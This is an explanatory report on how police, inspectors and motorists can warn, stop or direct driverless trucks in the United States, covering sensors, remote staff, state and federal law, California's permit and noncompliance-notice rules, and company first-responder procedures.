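# Stopping and instructing a driverless truck: signals, remote staff, emergency override and legal authority

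## What a driverless truck is, and how road users warn a truck that has a driver

A driverless truck is a heavy goods vehicle that travels on public roads with nobody in the cab. Cameras, radar, laser sensors and computers do the driver's work, and staff in a distant office monitor the fleet. Other people on the road sometimes need to warn, stop or redirect a truck, and some have the legal authority to require it. They would normally do this through the driver, but with a driverless truck they rely on sensors, telephones, remote staff and controls on the vehicle, and the arrangements vary by company and country.

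A motorist on a motorway might draw level with a truck that is holding its lane at 65 mph with an empty cab, and see fire at one of the trailer's wheels. Wheel fires tend to start when a dragging brake, a failing bearing or a soft tyre overheats, and they can spread from the tyre to the trailer and its load. The rearmost wheels are some fifty feet behind the cab, so the person best placed to notice a fire is often someone in the next lane. The motorist wants the truck to stop soon, somewhere the fire will hurt nobody.

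### What a driver does with a warning

A motorist who sees smoke coming from a truck with a driver can sound the horn. The driver has to hear it over the engine, work out that it is meant for this truck, and guess the reason, because a horn conveys almost no information. It might be a complaint about drifting out of lane. But a horn fairly reliably makes the driver check the mirrors, and a driver who sees smoke there will understand the warning.

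The driver sees flashed headlights in the same mirrors, and they are about as vague. American truckers flash their lights to tell the driver of an overtaking truck that the trailer has cleared and the truck can pull back in. Motorists flash to warn of a police car ahead, or because someone's lights are off. Drivers work out the meaning from context. If a car keeps flashing when there is nothing to pull in for, it probably means something else.

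Pointing gives the driver more information because it shows a location. It is also harder to interpret, since the driver must glance down into a car window, recognise the gesture as a message and follow the direction of the arm back to the trailer.

Citizens' band (CB) radio, the short-range two-way radio that truckers use on shared channels, is the only one of these signals that uses words. "Smoke off your trailer, left rear" needs no interpretation, and the driver can ask a question back. But few motorists own a set, and the truck driver must have one switched on. The message also reaches every truck within range, so each driver has to decide whether it is meant for them.

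A police car with its lights on leaves the driver the least to decide, because the law requires him to pull over. He may wonder whether the officer wants him to stop or just wants to get past, and he still chooses a place to stop, away from bridges and bends, where the shoulder is wide enough.

Most of these signals are poor, but they work because the driver can look in the mirror, smell burning rubber, feel the truck pull to one side, or stop and walk round the trailer. The motorist does not have to be clear or even right, because the driver can check a false alarm with a glance. A driverless truck has nobody in the cab to work out what a vague signal means.

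Public evidence on how driverless trucks handle such signals covers police stops better than warnings from other motorists. *Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) describes demonstrations that Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh developer of self-driving trucks, staged on its test track. In one, a police car pulled over a truck with no driver. The system recognised the lights, found a suitable place and stopped, and officers could then get information from a panel on the truck's side and contact the company. The other demonstrations listed include a tyre blowout, pedestrians, debris and a car that cut in and braked, but no horn, flashed headlights or pointing motorist. This is the company's own account of runs it arranged for analysts, investors and the press, so it is decent evidence that the truck can pull over for police but weak evidence of how often it would succeed at night in heavy traffic.

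### The system that replaces the driver

In a driverless truck, the driver is replaced by an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within the conditions the system was designed for. Aurora sells one called the Aurora Driver.

The industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, no human needs to take over, but the system works only on set roads and in set weather and speed ranges. Level 5 would have no such limits. The trucks in this report are Level 4, so a company can leave the seat empty on one motorway and not on another.

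The set of permitted conditions is called the operational design domain. It covers roads, weather, speeds, time of day and whatever else the designers specify, and companies widen it in steps. Aurora began night operations in August 2025, according to Trucking Dive. By February 2026, its executives had claimed to investors that the system could also run without a driver in rain, fog and heavy wind, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*.

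When an ADS cannot or should not continue, it brings the vehicle to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. In Aurora's blowout demonstration, this meant stopping on the shoulder. A truck stopped in a live lane may also count as having reached a minimal risk condition, even though it is a hazard to traffic behind it. The ADS must first detect a reason to stop. A blowout abruptly changes how the truck handles, but a wheel that has just caught fire far back on the trailer may at first change very little that the system measures.

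Companies also employ remote staff in two roles. A remote assistant gives the ADS information or advice while the ADS keeps driving. If a truck has stopped behind a lane closure, for example, the assistant might check the camera feed and confirm that the route through the cones is open, and the ADS then steers through it. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the truck over a data link. The quality of that link affects safety, because with a half-second lag at 65 mph, the truck is about 48 feet beyond where the screen shows it. News stories tend to call both jobs "remote operator", but a remote driver could stop the truck with the burning wheel directly, while a remote assistant could stop it only if the ADS accepts an instruction to stop.

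### Weight, speed and stopping distance

A fully loaded American articulated truck weighs 80,000 pounds (about 36 tonnes), roughly as much as twenty family cars. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* gives the same weight for driverless trucks.

At 65 mph a truck covers about 95 feet every second (65 × 5,280 ÷ 3,600), or 1.08 miles every minute.

A truck's stopping distance includes the distance it travels before the brakes take effect and the distance it travels while braking. The licence manual that US states give to commercial drivers gives an example for 55 mph on a dry road with good brakes. The truck travels 142 feet while an alert driver notices the hazard, 61 feet while the driver's foot moves to the pedal, and 216 feet while braking, for a total of 419 feet. The distance before braking grows in proportion to speed, and the braking distance grows with the square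 of speed. At 65 mph, the manual's figures scale to about 167, 72 and 302 feet, a total of about 540 feet (165 metres). An ADS may react faster than a person, which would shorten the first 239 feet. The 302 feet of braking depend on the brakes, tyres and road surface, and increase in rain.

That is the distance for an emergency stop, but a truck with smoke at the back should not brake flat out in a live lane. It has to find a shoulder, slow down and pull over, which takes longer. Even so, in the burning-wheel case the truck is likely to cover most of the distance before it starts braking, travelling 1.08 miles every minute while the motorist looks for a way to get the message through.

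### Who runs driverless trucks at the end of 2026

Aurora is the best-documented operator on American motorways. It launched commercial service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025 and has since opened or announced routes from Fort Worth to El Paso and Phoenix and from Dallas to Oklahoma City. Its published fleet numbers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they count different things.

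The figure of 109 comes from Aurora's application to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency that regulates how commercial trucks operate. Land Line's *Driverless truck fleets could expand with FMCSA exemption* (2026) reported in May that Aurora had told the agency it wanted to expand its fleet from 109 trucks to 200 by the end of the year. The 109 appears to be a count of every truck the company had, including those with a person aboard. Only about six months earlier, Trucking Dive had put the number of driverless trucks regularly carrying customers' freight at five.

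The narrower figure of about 20 comes from Hayek (2026), who wrote in The Epoch Times in October that Aurora had that many self-driving trucks "in on-road operations". This is the published number closest to how many a motorist could meet on the road. Then, on 28 October, Aurora gave shareholders a figure of more than 20 driverless trucks, and accounts of it differ. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that these trucks were built and about to join the fleet, which would make about 40 in all. A German investors' page from early December, *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), describes them as "built or in the fleet", which could mean the same 20.

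Aurora's July shareholder letter, as Hayek reports, set a target of 200 driverless trucks in operation by the end of the year. By the autumn, the target looked hard to reach because late parts and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026), and Aurora expected to reach 20 trucks a week only in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add about 80 trucks to the 20 or so new ones, for a total of 100 to 120 at New Year. Including the older 109 trucks would bring the fleet to a little over 200. Aurora could therefore end the year with a fleet of 200 but far fewer than 200 trucks running with an empty cab.

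Trucks called driverless have sometimes had a person on board. In 2025 Aurora's trucks carried an observer at the request of Paccar, the truck maker, which was worried about prototype parts. Aurora said its next generation of hardware, due in 2026, would end the arrangement. An observer's presence matters more to a motorist sounding a horn than whether the truck is called driverless, because an observer can at least hear it.

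Kodiak AI, Aurora's closest rival on Texas motorways, was still nearing its driverless highway debut on 1 December, according to *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026). In September it called its safety case (the organised argument, with evidence, that the trucks are safe enough to run without a driver) 93% complete, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported. Later that month its chief executive promised a first truck without a driver by the end of the year, according to *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026). Kodiak planned to take the safety operators out of trucks carrying IKEA's goods on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, starting in December, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *Kodiak to supply DTL with 75 driverless trucks for US highways*. It had already hauled more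 than 1,300 loads for IKEA, all with an observer aboard.

Einride, a Swedish company, runs its vehicles at relatively low speeds and does not plan to move motorway freight with its system until the first half of 2028. FleetOwner's *Einride eyes $250M in ’27 revenues, cash flow milestone the year after* (2026) reports that the company has 10 autonomous trucks and more than 260 electric ones. One of its services runs between a GE Appliances plant and a warehouse in Selmer, Tennessee.

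All of these companies forecast steep growth. Aurora's leaders expect about 1,000 trucks by the end of 2027 and 30,000 by 2030. Not all the orders behind such forecasts are binding. Charger Logistics' plan for up to 500 Aurora trucks is a non-binding letter of intent, while the carrier DTL Transport has signed a binding agreement for 75 from Kodiak, with deliveries from 2028. In October 2026 FMCSA removed one regulatory obstacle by allowing companies, for five years, to use flashing beacons on the cab of a stopped driverless truck instead of the warning triangles a driver would set out on the road. Very few motorists have yet encountered a truck with an empty cab, so there can be hardly any record of what happens when one of them tries to warn it.

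### Perception, action and authority

The motorist's ability to stop the burning truck depends on whether the truck can perceive the signal, whether it can act on it, and whether the motorist is entitled to give it. In a truck with a driver, the driver deals with all three.

A driverless truck must recognize a warning as well as detect it. Its microphones may pick up a horn and its cameras may record a car flashing its lights, but this does not help unless the software classifies the event as a message for the truck. Aurora's track demonstration offers some evidence that its software can recognize police lights in this way, but no evidence that it can recognize a stranger waving.

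The truck may keep going even when a warning reaches the company. Suppose the motorist calls the telephone number on the truck, reaches someone within a minute, and is believed. The truck will pull over only if the staff can instruct it to, the ADS carries out the instruction, and there is a shoulder to stop on.

People tend to overlook authority because it rarely comes up with a human driver. A motorist has no general power to order a truck off the road. She warns the driver, who checks the warning and decides whether to stop. Software can't make that judgement unless somebody designed it to, so the company has to decide beforehand how much weight to give a stranger's signal. If it gives too little, a burning truck will keep driving, and if it gives too much, anyone with a bright lamp can stop a loaded trailer on an empty road at night. Chris Hughes, who wrote to FMCSA opposing Aurora's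 application, argued that trucks without drivers would be "more susceptible to theft". He gave no figures, and trucks with drivers are robbed too, but a truck that stopped for everybody would be easier to rob.

A police officer clearly has the power to stop a truck, but it is harder to say who must obey when nobody is in the driver's seat.

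## Who may order a vehicle to stop in the United States, and who answers when it has no driver

American traffic law puts the duty to obey an officer on a person. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model that a national committee drafted for states to copy, forbids anyone to wilfully refuse a lawful order from an officer "invested by law with authority to direct, control or regulate traffic". It is not itself law, but most states have enacted something close to it. In Texas, where Aurora's trucks do much of their driving, section 542.501 of the Transportation Code provides that a person "may not wilfully fail or refuse to comply with a lawful order or direction" of a police officer.

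The words "person" and "wilfully" are hard to apply when the cab is empty. An ADS is not a person, so legislatures have had to decide who stands in for the driver, and state laws now do this reasonably well. An ADS that drives past an officer's raised hand because its cameras did not detect the hand has not wilfully refused to stop, and state laws have hardly addressed this problem.

### Who can give an order

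Police have the widest power. An officer can stop a truck, hold it, send it another way or wave it through a red light. Other people's powers are narrower and vary more between states. In California it is an offence to disobey a firefighter who wears a badge or insignia and is protecting crews and equipment. Washington State's code covers flaggers, police officers and firefighters together. The Texas section covers police, school crossing guards and the escort flaggers who accompany oversize loads, but not firefighters or ordinary road-work flaggers, whose authority there has to come from other laws.

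In California, any emergency response official can also send a company a message directing vehicles out of an area. The state's list of these officials, which the legal reference site FindLaw reproduces, includes dispatchers as well as police and first responders, so the sender may be nowhere near the road.

| Person | Source of authority | What they may order | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
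| Police officer | State vehicle codes, such as Texas Transportation Code 542.501 | Stop, wait, move on, take another route | The driver, or whoever state law treats as operator of an empty vehicle |
| Firefighter | Some state codes, such as California Vehicle Code 2801 | Stop or keep clear of crews and equipment | Same as for police |
| Flagger at road works | Named in some codes, such as Washington's; elsewhere, mostly the law on traffic control devices | Stop, or proceed slowly | Same as for police |
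| School crossing guard | State codes, including those of Texas and California | Stop for people crossing | Same as for police |
| School bus driver | State school bus laws | Nothing by word; the bus's flashing red lights create the duty to stop | Traffic in both directions, usually with an exception for divided roads |
| Weigh-station officer or roadside inspector | 49 CFR 396.9 and state law | Stop for weighing and inspection; stay put until repaired | The driver and the carrier |
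| Emergency response official in California | Vehicle Code 38751 | Leave or avoid an area | The manufacturer, under rules that cover only vehicles below 10,001 pounds |
| Carrier running the truck | Its control of the truck, and its federal duty to run safe vehicles | Stop, wait, reroute, end the trip | Its own staff, and the ADS through them |
| Ordinary motorist | None | Nothing, though anyone may warn | Nobody |

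The motorist who sees the burning wheel is at the bottom of this table, but her call can still have a legal effect. The federal rule 49 CFR 396.7 prohibits operating a truck in a condition likely to cause an accident or a breakdown. A truck found to be unsafe on the road may continue only to the nearest place where it can be repaired safely, and only if that is less dangerous to the public than leaving it where it is. So once the company has good reason to believe the caller, it has its own duty to deal with the truck.

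### The inspector's power

A roadside inspector can stop a truck that has broken no traffic law. The federal rule, 49 CFR 396.9, authorises FMCSA's special agents to inspect a carrier's vehicles in operation. State troopers carry out most roadside inspections, under state laws that adopt the federal rules.

The inspector declares a truck "out of service" and puts a sticker on it if its mechanical condition or loading would likely cause an accident or a breakdown. Nobody may operate the truck, and the carrier may not let anybody do so, until the repairs are complete. Towing counts as operating unless the tow truck uses a crane or hoist.

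This order works well enough on a driverless truck because it binds the carrier directly. The paperwork fits less well, because the federal rule has the driver take the inspection report to the carrier's next terminal. The carrier has 15 days from the inspection to certify the repairs. The inspector needs to make sure the company's remote staff know about the order at once, since the truck's sensors are not designed to detect a sticker on its own side.

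The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, the association of enforcement officials that sets the out-of-service criteria, approved a different arrangement for driverless trucks in 2022. Carrier staff trained by the Alliance inspect the truck before it leaves, to a standard that allows no defects, and the truck transmits the result to officers on its route. Officers would then not normally stop it for a routine inspection, though they could still stop it for an imminent hazard. This avoids having to get a truck with no driver through an inspection bay, but it relies on the carrier's own employees to find the faults.

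### Filling the empty seat

Federal law does not define who the driver of a driverless truck is. Land Line's *Autonomous trucks are hitting the road. Are the laws ready?* describes a patchwork of autonomous vehicle laws in more than half the states. A pending Ohio bill, HB1034, would allow trucks to run with nobody inside if the company has plans for system failures and police interactions, and would stop cities and counties from adopting conflicting rules. Its sponsor will probably have to reintroduce it next year.

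Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an ADS counts as the vehicle's operator for assessing compliance with traffic law while the ADS is engaged, whether or not the owner is in the vehicle. The ADS itself counts as licensed, so the lack of a licensed person aboard is not an objection.

Since 28 May 2026, under rules implementing SB 2807, which the Texas legislature passed in 2025, a company has needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run vehicles commercially with no human driver. The applicant must attest, among other things, that the vehicle can comply with traffic law, carries a recording device and insurance, and will reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. Texas sets no minimum number of test miles. The applicant must also give the state's Department of Public Safety a plan that tells first responders how to deal with the vehicle. The motor vehicles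 department can suspend or revoke the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

Arizona's 2021 statute treats an engaged automated driving system (ADS) as the driver or operator for the purpose of assessing compliance with traffic law. Before running vehicles without a human driver, a company must file a law enforcement interaction plan and a written statement similar to the one Texas requires. Software cannot pay a fine, and the governor's 2018 executive order, issued before the statute, addressed this by allowing police to cite the person testing or operating the vehicle.

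California's Vehicle Code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if there is none, the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. For a driverless truck, that might be whoever starts the trip from a depot or a remote office. The state's 2026 rules mostly avoid the need to identify the operator by putting the duties on the "manufacturer", which includes a company that fits an automated driving system to somebody else's truck.

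These definitions matter more as developers sell trucks to freight companies. Suppose DTL Transport owns the trucks it ordered from Kodiak and runs them as the carrier, while Kodiak keeps ownership of the ADS. A Texas speeding citation would go to Kodiak as operator, but an out-of-service order would bind DTL. In California, a traffic officer's complaint about the same truck would go to the manufacturer, presumably Kodiak again. In each case, an officer at the roadside would probably see DTL's name on the door.

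Naming an operator is enough to assign liability for speeding, which requires no intent, but not for disobeying an officer, which must be wilful. If the ADS misreads a gesture, a Texas prosecutor can identify the owner as the operator but would struggle to prove that the owner wilfully refused to obey. If the officer telephones a remote assistant, gives a lawful order and is refused, there is a person who understood the order and declined it. Obedience statutes are therefore much easier to apply to the company's staff than to the truck's mistakes, for which the state must rely mainly on its power over the company's permit.

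### California's rules for heavy trucks

California has the most detailed permit system. Until 2026 it barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads. In 2023 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to keep driverless trucks out, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on 28 April 2026, when it announced the new rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

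In California, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to carry freight commercially. Each phase requires 500,000 test miles for heavy trucks and 50,000 for light vehicles. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the adopted text for commercial service, lets companies count up to 400,000 of each phase's 500,000 miles from other states if they submit the same reports California would have required. The law firm Covington puts the total at a million miles before commercial service, at least 200,000 of them in California. Ten trucks each covering 500 miles a day would finish one phase in 100 days, so a company already running many trucks in Texas could meet these totals.

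A company with a deployment permit needs another 250,000 miles of testing before it can use a new type of road, enter a new area or raise its top speed by more than 15 mph. Up to 200,000 of those miles can be driven outside the state.

Each application must also include a safety case covering the truck's hardware, software and operations. Covington notes that the DMV has kept considerable discretion over what to accept, because the rules do not define the "unreasonable risk" that would justify a refusal.

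The rules also limit what a driverless truck may carry and where it may run. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* excludes oversize loads that need a permit, bulk liquids that need a tank endorsement on the driver's licence, household removals, and hazardous loads that must carry a warning placard under federal rules. The DMV narrowed the hazardous-load ban from an earlier draft after industry comments, to avoid barring routine goods such as household cleaning products, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Trucks must keep to specified routes that are legal for their size and weight. On local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, they may run only as part of a direct route between depots, shippers, fuel stops and similar places.

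Driverless trucks must also stop at California Highway Patrol weigh stations, so the state has not adopted the Alliance's plan for skipping them. The company's first responder interaction plan tells police and fire crews how to deal with its vehicles. The plan must describe how the truck will reach the inspection area without endangering other vehicles or pedestrians, and how the ADS will recognise signal lamps, message signs, pavement markings and an inspector's directions. The company certifies that the ADS and its remote staff can recognise and follow an inspector's instructions. The DMV does not appear to require a demonstration at a real weigh station, so it relies on the company's promise and the threat of taking away its permit.

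The package also regulates remote staff, override systems and electronic orders to clear an area, and requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds.

Truck developers mostly welcomed the rules. In Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, Daniel Goff of Kodiak praised their transparency and state oversight. The California Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, have promised legal action. Covington also thinks federal law might override some of the design requirements, such as the two-way voice device for emergency responders. That argument is about equipment and would not obviously limit the state's power to police how the trucks behave in traffic.

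### The notice of noncompliance

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw an autonomous car make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because there was no human driver (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance in such cases.

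Any California peace officer who sees an alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance can issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. The officer records the alleged violation, its time and place, the licence plate, and that the autonomous technology was engaged. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer at a traffic stop may tell the remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the vehicle with the registration and insurance papers. If a company employee arrives, the officer can hand it over instead. If there was no stop, the officer has 72 hours to send copies to the manufacturer and the DMV.

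The company must then forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The company does not have to answer the officer or explain itself at this stage, although some summaries, including Covington's, call this a duty to respond within 72 hours. The DMV can later ask for more information, including sensor data and any audio and video from the entire stop.

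The 72-hour period could cause trouble for trucks. The statute, in FindLaw's copy, starts it on the day the officer issues the notice but lets the DMV set a different period, and the DMV chose to count from receipt. A notice left in the document holder of an empty cab may stay there until the truck reaches a depot. Unless the officer had told the company's remote staff, the company could plausibly claim that it didn't receive the notice until then.

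The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's driverless permit if the company fails to forward a notice in time. It can impose the same sanctions if it finds that the way the vehicles drive poses an unreasonable risk. It can cut the number of vehicles, limit the area or weather in which they run, shorten their hours, or require a person on board. It normally has to give 15 days' notice before suspending a testing permit and 30 days before suspending a deployment permit, but it can act immediately against an imminent hazard. It can also act when FMCSA puts the carrier under a federal out-of-service order.

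### Whether a notice without a fine deters

The notice carries no fine, so it is not a ticket in the usual sense, although much of the coverage called it one. The obvious objection is that a company can file it away and change nothing.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on self-driving safety, told Rodriguez that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He saw some validity in the argument that keeping a tally of violations is enough, but for him the question was what happens as a result.

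In financial terms, the power to put drivers back is surely the strongest sanction in the package. The American Transportation Research Institute puts drivers' wages and benefits at close to a dollar a mile, so a truck doing 500 miles a day saves something like $500 a day by running without a driver. If the DMV ordered a person back into each of 100 trucks, the company would lose about $50,000 in savings every day, far more than a penalty of a few hundred dollars per violation.

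California's rules for driverless vehicles set no number of notices, and no rate per mile, at which the DMV must act, whereas a motorist who collects four points on a licence within twelve months faces suspension. The provisions on the notice also do not require the DMV to publish a tally, and a tally is a weaker incentive if customers, insurers and reporters cannot see it. The DMV could work out a rate, because companies must report their mileage monthly during testing and quarterly in commercial service.

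Officers will also see few violations, since a truck that follows too closely on an interstate at 3 a.m. will rarely do it in front of a patrol car. This is true of human truckers as well, but a fault in the ADS is likely to affect every truck running the same software. A single notice may therefore be evidence about a whole fleet, and the DMV should treat it that way. The objection that the notice deters little by itself is correct. Adding a fine would not fix that, but a published threshold for restricting the permit probably would.

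### When an officer and the company disagree

Suppose a highway patrol officer in California stops a driverless truck for a broken trailer light, then waves it on. The company's remote assistant has just seen that a trailer tyre is losing pressure and wants the truck to stay where it is.

The California rules seem to favour the officer. A company must certify that its remote staff will comply with an officer's commands during a traffic stop or an inspection, and that they will not cause the truck to move unless an officer directs it. The second commitment settles the case where the company wants to leave before the officer has finished. In the case of the tyre, the answer depends largely on what the officer's wave meant. If it meant that the truck was free to go, the company may leave but does not have to, and the truck can stay as long as it is legally parked. If it meant that the truck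 had to clear the shoulder, it was a command, which the company has certified that its remote staff will obey.

Under the federal rule on unsafe vehicles, the company can drive a truck with a failing tyre only as far as the nearest safe place for repairs, and only if that is less dangerous than leaving it where it is. An officer who knows about the tyre may well change the order, so the assistant should tell the officer first and refuse only if the danger is plain. A human driver would do this through the window, but the assistant needs a working voice link or a call from the officer.

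One part of the California rules explicitly supports the company's caution. If police or road-work staff send a truck on a detour, remote staff must follow their directions. If the detour would break a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure that the truck can park legally and check that it can travel the route before it goes. An officer directing traffic is unlikely to know the height of every bridge on the way. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) acknowledges that police may need to divert trucks when an emergency closes a motorway, and that the temporary route may lie outside a truck's normal one.

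The certification covers only stops and inspections, so when an officer directs traffic past a crash, the ordinary duty in the Vehicle Code applies instead. The company can then cite another of its certifications, that the ADS is designed to follow traffic law except when safety requires otherwise. That exception would excuse a truck that waits because somebody is standing in front of it, but it would be a poor excuse if the truck waits because its software could not confidently interpret the officer's arm signal.

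The Texas statute has no equivalent promise, so the conflict there depends on the general duty to obey. If the assistant understands a lawful order and refuses it without good reason, the refusal looks wilful. If the assistant agrees but the ADS does not move the truck, the case for an offence is weak, and the officer's practical remedy is to call a tow truck.

The carrier should refuse an officer's instruction to move the truck in only one case, when the truck is under an out-of-service order. If an inspector has put an out-of-service sticker on the truck for bad brakes and another officer, who has not seen it, waves the truck on, the order still applies. The carrier may not let the truck move until the brakes are fixed, and the remote assistant should tell the second officer about the sticker.

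## How police stop a driverless truck, approach it and take it over

An officer first has to get the truck onto the shoulder and know that it will stay there. The most detailed public account of how to do this without a driver is Embark's 2022 *Autonomous Truck Law Enforcement Interaction Procedure*. Applied Intuition, a software company, bought Embark, an American developer of self-driving trucks, in 2023. The procedure is no longer current, but the plans that other companies publish today follow much the same order.

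Embark's staff spent months asking officers in several states what they needed. A long-haul truck crosses many police jurisdictions, so the procedure could not depend on one agency's equipment. Police forces were also unlikely to buy hardware, or train every patrol officer, for trucks that were still very rare. Embark worked with the Travis County Sheriff's Office and the Texas Department of Public Safety on something officers could use the first time they encountered such a truck: a telephone number on the door, a status display and a box of papers.

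### Getting the truck onto the shoulder

The officer turns on the patrol car's emergency lights and drives to where the truck can detect them. Many officers leave the siren off on motorways because, as Embark explains, road noise, cab insulation and the length of the trailer may keep a truck driver from hearing it. The driver also can't see directly behind the trailer, so officers "peek out" by driving a little to one side, where the mirrors show them. Some instead overtake the truck and lead it onto the shoulder.

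Torc, Daimler Truck's self-driving subsidiary, puts all of its trucks' automation hardware on the tractor, according to its *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026). A patrol car close behind the trailer is therefore probably as hidden from the cameras as it would be from a driver, and moving partly out from behind the trailer makes it easier to see in both cases.

When the ADS on an Embark truck detected that police were trying to stop it, it sent a request to a technician in the company's control centre, who watched the video and confirmed that the truck should pull over. If no answer came within a set time, the ADS proceeded as if the police wanted the truck to stop. That default seems right, because a truck that needed permission to stop would fail to pull over for police whenever it lost its data link, which is worse than an unnecessary stop on the shoulder. The default still carries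 risks, since a stationary truck beside fast traffic is a hazard and anyone with a set of flashing lights could exploit it.

Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan* includes no such confirmation. The truck turns on its hazard flashers to acknowledge the police car, moves to the right shoulder and stops. The Command Center, Kodiak's round-the-clock control room, receives a notification. Aurora's design also alerts a remote assistant, who can help if the ADS needs it.

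Embark wanted the truck to stop fully out of the lane in a clear area, but neither Embark nor Kodiak limits how far the truck may travel while the ADS looks for such a place. An officer who follows it past several unsuitable stretches of shoulder may wonder whether it will stop at all. Kodiak's flashers help because they show, before the truck has found a place to stop, that the ADS has recognised the patrol car.

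### Detecting lights and sirens

A police light bar flashes a few times a second, so some of its lamps may be off in any single camera image. Software therefore has to compare images over perhaps a second to recognise the flashing. According to *Capability spotlight* (Djuric and Yang, 2022), Aurora used labelled video to train its system to associate rapid changes in the brightness and colour of vehicle-mounted lamps with emergency vehicles. Other things that flash beside a motorway, such as road-work signs, tow trucks and reflections in wet tarmac, can cause false alarms.

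At night the lamps are easier to detect, but the vehicle carrying them is harder to see, because bright LEDs spread glare across the camera image. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect with seven commercial driver-assistance systems, four object-detection models and 14 patterns of emergency lighting. The models' confidence scores for a car rose and fell with the flashes, sometimes dropping too low for the software to register a car. The researchers' correction raised the average score by 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two of the models. The result does not transfer directly to driverless trucks, because they also carry radar and laser sensors, which camera glare does not affect. But it suggests that software that first finds a car and then checks it for lamps could miss a police car at night.

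Microphones could help when the cameras have no view of the police car. Software can learn to recognise a siren's rising and falling pitch, although wind and tyre noise mask it at speed. In 2022 Djuric and Yang wrote only that Aurora was "looking into" training its system on siren recordings. Trucks from Bot Auto, a Houston developer, detect flashing lights, sirens or both, according to the company's *First Responder Interaction Plan*.

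Kodiak says its trucks yield to lights and sirens, but the sensors it lists are laser sensors, cameras, radar and a unit that measures the truck's own motion, with no microphone. If the list is complete, a Kodiak truck does not respond to a siren unless it can also see the lights. This should rarely matter in a traffic stop, because officers rely on their lights. It would matter more at a junction on a surface street, where a fire engine may be audible before it is visible.

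### Working out whom the lights are for

Most emergency vehicles that a truck meets are responding to something else. To estimate how often Aurora's trucks would meet one, Djuric and Yang counted about 10,000 police and emergency medical vehicles in Texas, assumed that a tenth were on the highways at any time, and calculated that there was one for every 70 or so of the state's 679,917 lane miles.

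That is wrong by a factor of ten, because a tenth of 10,000 is 1,000, which gives one vehicle per 680 lane miles. The conclusion that a truck has a good chance of meeting at least one per trip still holds. A four-lane motorway of about 240 miles, roughly the distance from Dallas to Houston, has 960 lane miles and would have one or two emergency vehicles on it at that rate.

This confusion is less serious than it sounds because state codes generally require drivers to pull to the right and stop for any emergency vehicle approaching with its lights and siren on, whoever it is after. A truck that stops for every police car behind it, as Kodiak's plan describes, will usually be obeying the law, but it will sometimes be in the way. In a video that accompanies Aurora's *Making way for emergency vehicles*, several emergency vehicles come up from behind along the shoulder, and the truck moves to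 the left of its lane to let them through. Pulling right would have blocked them.

Aurora based its approach to emergency vehicles partly on that of the former truck drivers on its staff. These drivers wait until they can tell whether the vehicle will affect their lane before deciding whether to slow down, change lanes or yield.

Aurora has also published the largest count of tests. Its *Collaborating with first responders* reports more than 800 road tests at more than 10 data collection events, with partners that included the police and fire departments of Frisco, Texas, and the Ohio State Highway Patrol. The company has also met more than 50 police, fire and ambulance departments. These are all Aurora's own figures, and its *Trust and Transparency* instead attributes the 800 tests to work with the Frisco police alone. Neither page gives a success rate.

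Some of the tests may not have involved automated driving. On 19 and 20 December 2023, a Frisco officer pulled over an Aurora truck several times on Interstate 45, between Palmer and Ennis. Keaveney, a policy manager at Aurora, writes in *Aurora Innovation Partners with Frisco Police Department for Self-Driving Safety* that a licensed driver was at the wheel while the ADS ran in the background, recording how it tracked the police car.

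Such sessions collect useful data in real traffic, in this case including a police car making an emergency U-turn on a frontage road, but they don't show that the truck can pull itself over. CDLLife's *Texas troopers help teach self-driving semi trucks how to recognize emergency vehicles* reports that Bot Auto has also run day and night sessions with Texas troopers, but on a closed course at a Texas A&M University campus.

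Better evidence on that point comes from the demonstration on Aurora's test track and from one that Embark staged in August 2022. *Autonomous vehicle developers provide a look at law enforcement interaction* (Quimby, 2022) describes Embark's as the first known public demonstration of a routine traffic stop of an autonomous truck on a public highway. The companies arranged both demonstrations themselves. Nobody has published how often driverless trucks miss a genuine stop or pull over for lights meant for someone else.

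### Knowing that the truck will stay put

An officer walks up on the passenger side, which keeps the truck between the officer and the traffic. Embark put a large decal on the driver's side to direct officers to the passenger side. If the truck had a human driver, the officer would then look for hands on the wheel and listen for the engine. When the cab is empty, the officer needs some other sign that the truck will not move.

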